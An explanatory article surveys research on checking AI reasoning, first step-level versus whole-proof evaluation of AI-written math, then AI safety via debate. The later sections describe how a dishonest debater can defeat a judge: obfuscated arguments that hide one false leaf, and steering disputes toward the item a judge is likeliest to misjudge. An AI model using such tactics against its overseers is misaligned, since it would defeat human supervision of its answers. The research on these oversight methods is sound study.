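Even researchers who do ask whether a step is correct use different rules. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens. Half the pens are blue, and each blue pen costs 2 dollars. The shop also has 3 notebooks at 5 dollars each. Someone works out the total price of the blue pens and the notebooks:

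| Step | Local check | Label under Pandit and colleagues' rule | Label under Mukherjee and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 12 × 8 = 98 pens. | Fail | Incorrect | Own error |
| Half are blue, so there are 49 blue pens. | Pass | Incorrect | Accumulation error |
| The notebooks cost 3 × 5 = 15 dollars. | Pass | Correct | Correct |
| The total is 49 × 2 + 15 = 113 dollars. | Pass | Incorrect | Accumulation error |

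(There are really 96 pens, and the total is 111 dollars.)

Pandit and colleagues count a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or builds on one, which is a truth check by subtree verification. An evaluator who correctly checked each of the four steps here on its own would agree with their labels on only two. Mukherjee and colleagues separate a step's own errors from accumulation errors, so their labels can be used to score either kind of check. ProcessBench, an older benchmark, requires evaluators to find only the first error, so the last three steps would not count.

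### Judging a step only under its premises

A solution written as a list of steps doesn't show which earlier steps each new step uses. Mukherjee and colleagues have a language model add these links. They define a step's *premises* as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, and call the linked solution a *premise-augmented reasoning chain*, or PARC. It resembles an evaluation tree, except that several steps can share a premise.

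The method has three stages:

1. For each step, a model reads the solution up to that point and names the step's premises.
2. A model looks for calculation errors in the step on its own, then checks its logic with only the premises in view.
3. A program follows the links through the solution. If a step passed but one of its premises is incorrect, the program labels it an accumulation error.

The model makes the local checks, and the program works out what they imply for later steps. ARES handles the same problem probabilistically, by sampling which earlier claims to trust.

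Missing a premise does more harm than naming an extra one, because a sound step may look unsupported without it. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises, and 86% of those it named were right. Mukherjee and colleagues also asked models about every pair of steps separately. This took many more calls, and the models often named steps that mattered only indirectly.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the whole method on solutions that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote for four sets of math problems. Some solutions had correct answers, some had incorrect ones, and a third group had been correct until GPT-4o planted errors in them. They report that the premise-based method was 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate than a model that saw all the earlier steps and chose a label directly.

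The gain was uneven across the kinds of step. These are the shares of steps labeled correctly in grade-school solutions with incorrect answers:

| Model | What it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All earlier steps | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 96% | 48% | 13% |
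| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

The largest improvement was in detecting accumulation errors, which the program identified by following links. But the models also found more of the steps' own errors when they had less to read. However, they became less accurate on correct steps, particularly Llama.

Accuracy fell much more for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. On competition problems, its average accuracy fell from 60% to 55% when it saw only the premises. In solutions with correct answers, its accuracy fell from 91% to 51%, so it was rejecting about half of the steps it should have passed.

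These results support giving an evaluator only the context a step needs, but they do not show whether evaluators are more accurate on steps than on whole solutions, because both methods judged one step at a time. The results also depend on reference labels from another AI model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and found problems with the error labels in five.

Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. In grade-school solutions, GPT-4o labeled 87% of steps correctly when the errors were planted and 65% when they occurred naturally. A company that tests its auditors with planted errors may therefore overestimate their accuracy on natural ones.

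### Step scores and solution scores on the same proofs

Pandit and colleagues tested evaluators on much harder material. They gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions, which had 1,860 steps in total. Human experts, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, judged every step and found 58% correct. A step also failed if it used a result without stating or applying it properly.

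The main measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct items an evaluator accepts and the share of incorrect items it rejects. An evaluator that accepts everything scores 50%. GPT-5 was the best of the 29 evaluators, with 86.5% on steps and 89.7% on whole solutions.

This does not mean that whole solutions are easier to judge, because GPT-5 never judged one directly. Pandit and colleagues derived the verdict on each solution from GPT-5's step verdicts, passing the solution only if every step passed. They describe this task as more forgiving, because the evaluator can be wrong about many steps and still be right about the solution. If six of ten steps are incorrect and the evaluator flags only one of them, it misjudges five steps but still correctly rejects the solution.

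When the verdict on a whole solution is derived from verdicts on its steps, one false alarm is enough to reject a sound solution. An evaluator that accepts each correct step 95% of the time would accept a sound nine-step solution only 63% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

The models that wrote the solutions were also more accurate on single steps than on whole solutions. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Errors tended to appear after the first few steps, and every step that built on an error also counted as incorrect. An auditor who sampled a single step from one of these solutions would probably find it correct, even though the whole solution was almost certainly wrong.

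Pandit and colleagues compared two ways of finding the first error in a solution. They either asked the evaluator for that error directly or had the evaluator label every step and took the first one it rejected. Labeling every step raised GPT-5's balanced accuracy from 70.6% to 76.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5% to 66.1%.

Weaker models did not reliably benefit from labeling every step. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6 on a related score that penalizes lopsided verdicts. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labeling every step makes a model look more closely, which helps only if the model can recognize a mistake.

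The weakest evaluators passed nearly every step. Seed-OSS-36B, which was stronger than many, accepted a step that claimed a general result but proved it for only one input, and an argument by cases that left out a case. An evaluator can find both faults from the step alone, by comparing the step's claim with its proof.

Extra effort helped when the evaluator put it into one careful judgment. The step score of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, rose from 59.7 to 70.9 with the longest reasoning setting. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments made almost no difference. Quick judgments of a proof, unlike the votes in the Towers of Hanoi, may all miss the same flaw.

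### Research-level proofs reviewed both ways

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) directly compares separate verdicts from step-level and whole-proof review on the same 21 AI-written proofs. The proofs answer questions from First Proof, a set of problems that came up in mathematicians' own research. Experts judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 flawed.

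Sun's method has the model write out each step in more detail instead of just looking for errors. For every step, the model lists what the step takes from the proof itself, what it takes from outside mathematics and which routine facts it uses. The model has to prove each outside result or cite a precise source, and explain why the result applies. The step stays "open" until the model has done this.

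The model can call a step flawed only if it identifies a specific false statement or invalid inference, and another pass then tests that objection. The method accepts a proof only when every step is verified, so it can reject a proof without finding an error in it.

This goes beyond a local check. An outside theorem would be a leaf in an evaluation tree, and a local check would take it as given.

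Sun compared the method with three simpler ones, all using versions of GPT-5.4, and ran each three times. The table gives the averages:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Correct overall (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, ordinary prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Whole proof, strict prompt | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence, no record of sources | 9 | 9 | 18 |
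| Full step-level method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Whole-proof review caught about 8 of the 10 flawed proofs. The full method caught all 10, but it also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. Plain sentence-by-sentence review judged as many proofs correctly overall as the full method did, so most of the improvement may come from going through the proof slowly rather than from the detailed records.

The results of these two versions differ by only one flawed proof. That proof relies on a general rule about how a certain number changes when one space covers another. The rule is false for the infinite spaces in the proof, but the step that applies it is valid. All three simpler methods accepted the proof. The full method requires a source for the rule, and no source exists because the rule is false.

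The perfect score on flawed proofs was also partly luck. In a follow-up, Sun shortened this proof, added an assumption to remove a distraction and ran the full method ten times. The method accepted the proof once, after the model passed the faulty step without examining it carefully. Sun also found rejections based on the mistaken objection that the step contradicted what came before. The step was part of a proof by contradiction, which is meant to reach a contradiction.

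The valid proofs that the method failed to verify relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. For one problem, experts assume that the groups are *linear*, meaning that matrices can represent them. The model did not assume this, because it is not true of all such groups. When Sun supplied the assumption and a reference solution, the model verified the proof. A reviewer strict enough to catch false unstated premises will also object to true ones that everyone in the field accepts.

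With 21 proofs, a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance. The methods also differed in effort, because step-level review could continue for many rounds and search the literature, while the ordinary whole-proof review was a single prompt.

The comparison is complicated by another result, in which a single prompt asking Gemini 3.1 Pro to find flaws or gaps gave the right verdict on all 21 proofs. Sun suspects that Gemini's training included public discussion of these problems. If so, the result doesn't show how well a strong model can review the whole of an unfamiliar proof.

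### When step-by-step instructions make graders too strict

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, studied whole-proof review on a larger scale. Six models judged AI-written olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. Their balanced accuracy, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-5's score of 89.7% on whole solutions, because the proofs were different and GPT-5 judged only steps.

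One of the three prompts told the grader to evaluate the proof strictly, step by step. It caused the largest drop in accuracy, 27.3% for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, because graders rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a grader working step by step may miss how the overall structure resolves an apparent inconsistency. Sun's model made this kind of mistake when it objected to a contradiction in a proof by contradiction.

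The prompt's strictness could also explain the drop. In Sun's comparison, sentence-by-sentence review accepted slightly more valid proofs than whole-proof review did. The sentence-by-sentence review also tested each objection in a further pass, which may have prevented many false alarms.

Smaller models had the opposite problem and accepted more flawed proofs than larger models did. Naik and colleagues describe two ways this happened. Sometimes the grader repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and agreed with it. Other times it filled in a missing justification and passed the proof as if the justification had been there. An auditor who silently adds a coverage claim makes this second mistake.

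One remedy was a prompt that uses this habit. It tells the grader to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair took more than trivial changes.

### Accepting an answer only when every step passes

An organization may care less about the score on each step than about which final answers it can use. Gupta and colleagues treated their system of step-by-step AI judges as a filter, and measured how much it improves the accepted answers and how many it discards. They used *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run:

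| Questions | First answers that were correct | Accepted answers that were correct | Attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 56.3% | 87.6% | 35.0% |
| Competition math | 48.9% | 94.7% | 21.1% |
| Easier math | 96.7% | 98.5% | 86.7% |

("Correct" here means that the answer matched the answer key.)

The filter helped most on questions the model often got wrong, but it also left most attempts at those questions unanswered. The competition figure is based on only 19 accepted answers. The easier questions left little room for improvement.

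Coverage could be low because attempts failed before any judge saw them. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of the 88 completed attempts ended this way because the system could not write the answer as a valid series of steps. Counting these as rejected arguments would make the judges look much more demanding than they were.

A simpler filter did nearly as well on the science questions. Gupta and colleagues had the model answer each question eight times and accepted the answer only if all eight agreed. This generated about as much text as the step-level system, which produced 8.5 times as much as a single answer. The simpler filter also accepted answers to 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were correct. The step-level system scored 4.8 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the simpler filter could be just as good.

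The step-level system also produces an argument that someone can inspect, which eight matching answers do not. Gupta and colleagues gave the accepted arguments for the science questions to other AI auditors, without the answer key. The auditors accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of them, depending on how Gupta and colleagues combined the verdicts, although 87.6% of the answers were correct. The auditor that reviewed all 105 arguments rejected 25 that had correct answers.

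The auditors may have been right that many correct answers had poor support. But they saw a shortened version of each argument, so some of the gaps may not have been in the original. No human expert or formal proof checker determined whether the auditors were right.

Agreement between auditors was often poor. Gupta and colleagues measured it with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two pairs of open-weight auditors scored 0.038 and −0.005, although each auditor accepted roughly nine in ten arguments. Two auditors who each accepted 90% of the arguments at random would agree 82% of the time. Such high acceptance rates can lower kappa, but the auditors were clearly not flagging the same arguments as faulty. A pair of proprietary auditors scored 0.573 on the 57 arguments both had reviewed.

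Hidden premises were the most common objection from the system's judges. Misapplied theorems accounted for 24.6% of the objections, invented citations for 14.9% and arithmetic for 11.2%. Nobody checked whether these objections were right, and Gupta and colleagues did not have a judge read the whole solutions for comparison, so these figures don't establish that step-level review is especially good at exposing hidden premises.

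### How people manage

Evidence about human evaluators is less direct, because the studies measure one task at a time. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the grading of whole solutions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 AI models they tested matched this agreement.

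Even experts who read a whole proof often disagree about exactly how good it is, though Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% when competition graders only have to judge a proof right or wrong. The grades in their own study follow a marking scheme that gives points for particular parts of a proof, so grading a whole solution already involves some decomposition.

Long reasoning by AI models is harder for people to follow. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in one example. Several complained about its length and repetition. Four said they could not trace conclusions to their premises because the model kept branching and correcting itself. To check a single step, an evaluator has to know which earlier statements it depends on, and these users often could not tell.

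Chen and colleagues then built a tool that finds premises the way PARC does and displays the links between steps. In interviews, 16 participants said it helped them locate errors and their causes. The interviews did not compare people's accuracy on single steps with their accuracy on whole solutions. The closest test of that with human judges is Ought's film-review experiment, in which an extra level of decomposition brought no clear benefit.

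### Which errors each kind of review catches

Some errors are not in any single step. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes several kinds of failure, based on experts' comments on First Proof answers.

In one answer, a model had to smooth a surface made of flat pieces. It correctly showed how to do this near each corner, but it never checked that the adjustments around neighboring corners were compatible, so it didn't show that the whole surface could be smoothed. A reviewer who checked only the corners would have found no mistake, because the mistake was in the step that combined them.

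In another answer, the model replaced the mathematical objects in the question with simpler ones and solved the simpler problem instead. Every step of such a solution can be valid and every leaf true. To catch the substitution, a reviewer has to compare the final result with the original question, as Lamport's Q.E.D. step requires.

Unsupported premises may be more common than either. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee generated eight proofs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a manual audit found at least one important unsupported claim in each. In one, the whole proof followed from a false central assumption that was presented as a "fundamental result" without a source.

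They also built a program that searches for phrases like "well-known" and passes those sentences to a model. All five claims it confirmed were real problems, but it missed four of the eight proofs. Those four applied a result outside the conditions where it holds and contained no such phrase. Eight proofs from one model are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the missed cases show why a reviewer needs to check both that a theorem exists and that its conditions are met.

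Together, these studies suggest the following division of labor:

| Kind of error | Review of single steps | Review of the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation or inference | Good at finding it if the evaluator is capable and sees the right premises | Weaker evaluators may repeat the mistake |
| Accumulation error | Passes the step, unless someone traces its premises | Catches it if the evaluator finds the original mistake |
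| Hidden premise | Can find it if every claim needs a source | The evaluator may fill the gap without noticing |
| Parts that do not fit together | Misses it, except at the step that combines them | Can find it, though the solution may look complete |
| Solution to a different problem | Misses it, except where the result is compared with the question | Can find it by making that comparison |

Reviewing each step usually takes more work than reviewing whole solutions. Human annotation for Hard2Verify took over 500 hours, or at least 16 minutes per step, including several rounds of review. At that pace, verifying the earlier tree of 364 steps and leaves would take about 98 hours. False alarms add more work, since someone has to recheck every sound solution that the evaluators reject.

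Evaluators can also combine the two kinds of review. Naik and colleagues identified only 108 of 140 known errors with even their strictest prompt, but nearly all of them with 12 prompts together. However, rejecting a proof whenever any one of the prompts yields an objection would reject too many correct proofs. They built a panel of 12 calls to the same model: five general readings of the whole proof and seven specialized ones, including a step-by-step check and a check of how the proof uses theorems. The panel accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. This raised the balanced accuracy of the smaller models by up to 9.1%, but it requires 12 readings of every proof.

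## Can one local check settle a dispute about the whole tree?

One local check can settle a dispute about the root if two knowledgeable parties choose the step that a judge examines. One party, the *defender*, offers a tree in support of an answer, and the other, the *challenger*, says the answer is false. They search the tree for a single item on which they disagree, rather than showing the judge the whole tree.

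### How the dispute moves down the tree

The procedure starts with the root as the disputed answer:

1. If the disputed answer is a leaf, the judge checks whether it is true, and the dispute ends.
2. Otherwise, the challenger looks at the answer's children. If the challenger rejects one of them, that child becomes the disputed answer, and the parties start again from instruction 1.
3. If the challenger accepts every child, the parties disagree only about the step. The judge makes a local check of it, and the dispute ends.

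The answers disputed along the way form the *disputed path*. Each move goes down one level, so on a finite tree without loops the parties must reach a leaf or stop at a step. In the earlier tree, which has five levels below the root, they make at most five moves, and the judge examines one item instead of 364.

The proof that the right party wins has two cases. In the first, the root is false, and the challenger is honest and can tell which answers are false. Whenever the disputed answer has a false child, the challenger moves the dispute to that child, so the disputed answer is always false. If the dispute reaches a leaf, the judge finds the leaf false. If it stops at a step, the answer is false but its children are all true, so the step is invalid and the judge rejects it.

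Suppose the root is true, and an honest defender has built a tree with only valid steps and true leaves. Wherever the challenger takes the dispute, the judge finds a valid step or a true leaf, so the defender wins.

A local check normally provides no evidence about the children. But here both parties have accepted the children, so they are true if at least one party is honest and well informed. Barnes and colleagues told the judges of their human debates to assume that one debater is honest and to treat a claim as true if both debaters accept it.

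A defender with a true answer can still lose if the tree supports it poorly. In the lucky migration, a challenger could accept both children, point out that they do not establish "no data can be lost", and win even though the company loses no data. A rejected step therefore doesn't show that the root is false unless the challenger disputes only false answers.

### Finding one instruction among a million

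*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the procedure to a long computation by repeatedly halving it. Suppose two parties ran the same program for 1,048,576 steps and agree on the contents of memory at the start but not at the end. They compare their records at the midpoint. If the records match there, the disagreement arose in the second half; otherwise, it arose in the first.

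Suppose the records match up to step 700,000 and differ from step 700,001 onward:

| Round | Compare memory after step | Records | Interval still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Same | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | Different | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Same | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | Different | 655,360 to 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,001 | Different | 700,000 to 700,001 |

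After *k* rounds, the interval contains 2²⁰⁻ᵏ steps, so after 20 rounds it contains one. The judge takes the memory contents that both parties accept for step 700,000, runs the next instruction and sees whose record is right. This works even if the records differ in several places, because the parties always agree at the start of the interval and disagree at its end.

Each node in the tree holds a claim that running the program between two points turns one memory state into another, and its children hold the same kind of claim about the two halves of that run. If both halves are right, so is the whole. Every step of the decomposition is therefore valid, and the dispute always ends at a leaf.

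### The software update in dispute

Disputes about the software update can end at a step as well as at a leaf. The challenger's choices depend on what is wrong:

| Fault | The challenger accepts | The judge examines |
|---|---|---|
| The migration skips the archived invoices | "The tests pass", "speed is unchanged" and "old tables are kept for 30 days" | The leaf "the migration copies every table" |
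| The new database cuts off long notes | All four leaves, on the loose reading | The step to "no data can be lost" |
| Customers can open each other's invoices | All three children of the root | The step to "this software update is safe to release" |

In the last case, an auditor working alone would have to think of security unprompted. Here, the challenger raises it and can show the judge someone else's invoice. The judge then only has to decide whether an update with this fault is safe. But if the challenger hasn't thought of security either, nobody disputes the step.

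### Competing provers and hired servers

Computer scientists studied such disputes long before anyone proposed them for AI safety. In a *refereed game*, a verifier with limited computing power questions two provers with unlimited power, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". The prover with the right answer is honest. According to *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014), Feige and Kilian's 1997 paper showed that with one round of questions, the verifier can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the moderate-memory class mentioned earlier. The 1997 paper also showed that with a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the length of the input, the verifier can solve exactly the problems in EXP, which a computer can solve in exponential time.

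The many-round result depends on private messages. *Class Description*, a catalog entry on refereed games, notes that the game covers only PSPACE if the verifier cannot hide anything from the provers.

Since no real prover has unlimited computing power, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, consider a client who pays several ordinary servers to run a program. Their method works for any efficiently computable function. The client gets the correct answer if at least one server is honest, however many are dishonest, whereas the voting method that solved the Towers of Hanoi needed right answers to outnumber wrong ones. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype called Quin that handled ordinary Windows programs and ran on live cloud servers.

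### Debate as a way to supervise AI

Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through such disputes. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the weather, because each reply addresses only the last disputed point.

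For the theory, they replace the human with an efficient program *H* that accepts or rejects the debate. Alice has a winning strategy for question *q* if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

This means she can make a statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she can respond with another statement *x*₂, and so on until *H* accepts. With a polynomial number of statements, perfect play gives correct answers to every problem in PSPACE. Like Feige and Kilian, Irving and colleagues assume parties with unlimited computing power. They call the result an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve all such problems.

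They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. The researchers then had two players, who could see the whole image, take turns choosing the pixels. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance, but only 74.4% if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The difference shows how much a liar gains by not having to commit to one claim. Both players were search programs that could consult the judge while planning their moves, so the experiment provides little evidence about human judges.

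Later work made the assumptions about computing power more realistic. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest party simulates only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest party uses exponentially many. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains the basic version with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. One AI system carries out the whole review, predicting what a human expert would say whenever the instructions call for judgment, such as whether a study has clear flaws. The other points to one step it considers wrong. A human answers at most one question, however many predictions the review contains.

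The judge may not have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a circuit of *s* logic gates, each with two inputs. One party writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's location, which takes log₂ *s* bits, plus its output and two inputs. For 1,048,576 gates, that is 23 bits. But one party has to write out the entire computation, whereas halving avoids this by taking 20 rounds. The paper's result again assumes parties with unlimited computing power.

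### Disputes over money on a blockchain

Some blockchains already use this procedure. Ethereum is a public ledger maintained by many computers, and running programs on it is expensive. Arbitrum processes transactions elsewhere and posts claims about the results on Ethereum, which has no way of knowing whether they are right. Anyone who has processed the same transactions and got a different result can post a rival claim. Arbitrum's *BoLD* describes how the two sides then narrow their disagreement:

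| Level | What the parties compare | Maximum number of halvings |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of transactions | Up to 2²⁶ blocks | 26 |
| Large steps within one block | Up to 2¹⁹ large steps | 19 |
| Instructions within one large step | Up to 2²³ instructions | 23 |

In the longest possible dispute, 68 halvings narrow 2⁶⁸ instructions (about 300 billion billion) to one. A program on Ethereum then runs that instruction to determine the winner.

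At each level, the parties commit to their whole list of intermediate results with a short code computed from it. They can later prove that a result was on the list, but they cannot change the list without changing the code.

Deposits discourage false claims. On Arbitrum One, the main network, a party has to deposit 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) before posting claims, and the lower levels of a dispute require further deposits of 555 and 79 ether. Honest parties get their deposits back, while the losers' deposits go to the treasury of the ArbitrumDAO, which governs the network. Giving winners most of that money could encourage people to start disputes with themselves.

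Without deposits and deadlines, an attacker could lose one dispute after another and still delay everyone's withdrawals. Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* explains that the network used to limit this risk by letting only approved parties check claims.

Under the current rules, Ethereum can confirm an unchallenged claim after 6.4 days. During a dispute, a claim's clock runs only while no rival claim contradicts it. If a dishonest party stops responding, the honest claim's clock keeps running until Ethereum can confirm it. The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation* gives a limit of about 12 days for a whole dispute.

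This system went live on the main network in 2025, but its use is still limited. According to Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD*, Arbitrum One is the only network owned by the ArbitrumDAO where anyone may take part. Arbitrum's *BoLD adoption for Orbit chains* says that the developers cannot endorse open participation on networks with other settings. Researchers are discussing replacements. *Fraud Proof Protocols* favors a hybrid that would use cryptographic proofs of correct computation only when someone challenges a claim.

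### Why human debates needed an extra branch

Barnes and colleagues found free-form debates between people unreliable, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on each one. This was partly because dishonest debaters avoided questions about the weak parts of their arguments. The researchers therefore had debaters pick one claim from each round and make it the subject of the next.

However, a dishonest debater could then make an argument in which every claim was true but the conclusion was false. Suppose the debater says there are five prime numbers up to 10, which is one too many. Adapting an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debater might support this with two subclaims:

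- There are three primes from 1 to 5.
- There are two primes from 5 to 10.

Both subclaims are true if each range includes its endpoints, because the first range contains the primes 2, 3 and 5, and the second contains 5 and 7. The total is wrong because it counts 5 twice. An honest opponent who can dispute only the subclaims has to dispute a true one and loses.

Barnes and Christiano describe the remedy of adding a question to each round about which answer is better given that round's subquestions and answers. The honest debater can move the dispute to this question and explain that 5 appears twice. This is instruction 3 of the descent procedure, except that the debaters can split this question into subquestions too if the judge cannot settle whether the step holds. Halving a computation does not need the extra branch because its steps are always valid.

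Human debaters also build the tree as they go, so it isn't guaranteed to be finite. A dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reaches anything the judge could decide. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by making debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next.

### What the single check depends on

The procedure needs at least one honest party. If both parties accept a false child, the dispute never reaches the judge. An honest party can still lose to a much more capable opponent, so Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both roles. On Arbitrum, the honest party also needs enough money to stay in the dispute.

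The honest party must be able to tell which child is false. Someone who ran a program has every intermediate result and can see where two records diverge. In other fields, a challenger may know that an answer is false without being able to find the error.

Meanings have to stay fixed as the dispute moves down. Arbitrum's codes ensure this for exact data, while human debates need something like cross-examination.

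The procedure can also fail when steps involve chance. A record of 20 coin flips, all heads, has a probability of about one in a million, but no single flip is implausible. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest party could choose the random events in a simulation this way, so halving works only when the outcome of each step is fixed. In the 2023 protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the two parties generate the random events together to address this problem.

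Finally, the judge has to get the last check right. In Arbitrum, the program on Ethereum runs one instruction and should get the right result unless it has a bug. A human judge may not know the words in the disputed step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a long mathematical proof that comes down to whether one statement about "functors" follows from three others. They suggest that a judge who has never heard of functors could still check the inference, but they leave open whether people can do this reliably. They also worry that belief bias could lead a judge to side with whoever defends a familiar falsehood.

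The judge gives only one verdict, so its errors do not accumulate as they would over all 364 items. But the judge's average accuracy overstates how reliable that verdict is. A dishonest challenger will steer the dispute toward the valid step that the judge is most likely to reject, so the check's reliability depends on the judge's accuracy on the most confusing item in the tree.

### Directed checks and random checks

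An auditor who samples items at random is unlikely to find the fault when only one item is faulty. With 364 items, the auditor would have to check 346 to have a 95% chance of finding it. In the computation of 1,048,576 steps, a random sample of 1,000 would include the one faulty instruction about once in a thousand attempts, whereas an able challenger finds it in 20 rounds.

If the judge passes an item that a challenger chose, that is strong evidence for the root, provided the challenger was able and motivated to find a fault. If the judge passes a randomly chosen item, that is weak evidence for the root, but it doesn't depend on anyone's skill or motives. Unlike a random sample, disputed items can't be used to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, because challengers look for the worst items.

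## What happens when nobody can find the faulty step?

A challenger has to find a faulty step before leading the judge to it. In an *obfuscated argument*, both parties know that the conclusion is false, but neither can say which step is wrong. A dishonest party can build such an argument on purpose.

Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had run more debates about physics puzzles, under rules that already dealt with evasion, shifting meanings and endless loops. They chose judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but missed at least one easy physics question, so that a judge could follow an argument without already knowing the answer.

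As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied, including puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches, neither half of the tree looked more likely to contain the mistake, and they knew no easier way to find it than checking every node. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could do better.

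### No prime factor below X, none above X

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors.

The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself because a test says so, and supports the test with two claims: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right about such numbers. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two other claims:

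- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor above X, apart from possibly itself.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one could factor the number by asking the same question about smaller and smaller ranges. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the test, saying that one of the claims about it must be wrong but that it is hard to say which.

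Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument and two debaters who disagree about it. One says a flaw is unlikely enough that the judge should trust the argument, and the other says it isn't. Any step the judge checks is correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a proof about the test is much easier to check than a claim about factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is evidence for the proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart because the honest ones were also long and depended on many claims at once. Two honest trees had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree written out. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge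 often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

### A recipe for hiding one error

Barnes and Christiano also use formal logic to describe how a dishonest debater can defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then claims "A" and "A implies F", which together prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

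The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements B and C:

| Claim | First support | Second support |
|---|---|---|
| A | B implies A | If B implies A, then A |
| A implies F | C implies that A implies F | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

Every step is valid, and exactly one of the four supports is false. For example, if A is true and C is false, the false support is at the bottom right. Each further round doubles the number of leaves without adding another false one, so after ten levels only one of the tree's 1,024 leaves is false.

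All the local checks in this tree pass because the steps are valid. An auditor who checks the truth of 50 random leaves has about a 5% chance of finding the false one. The descent procedure does no better, because an honest challenger who has to guess between two halves ten times has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf. The honest party can say only that each leaf has a 0.1% chance of being false. This estimate is reasonable, but the judge can't use it to tell the argument from one in which every leaf is true.

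In a physics debate, a debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if the answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say, and it has to support the answer if the judge assumes it is true. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

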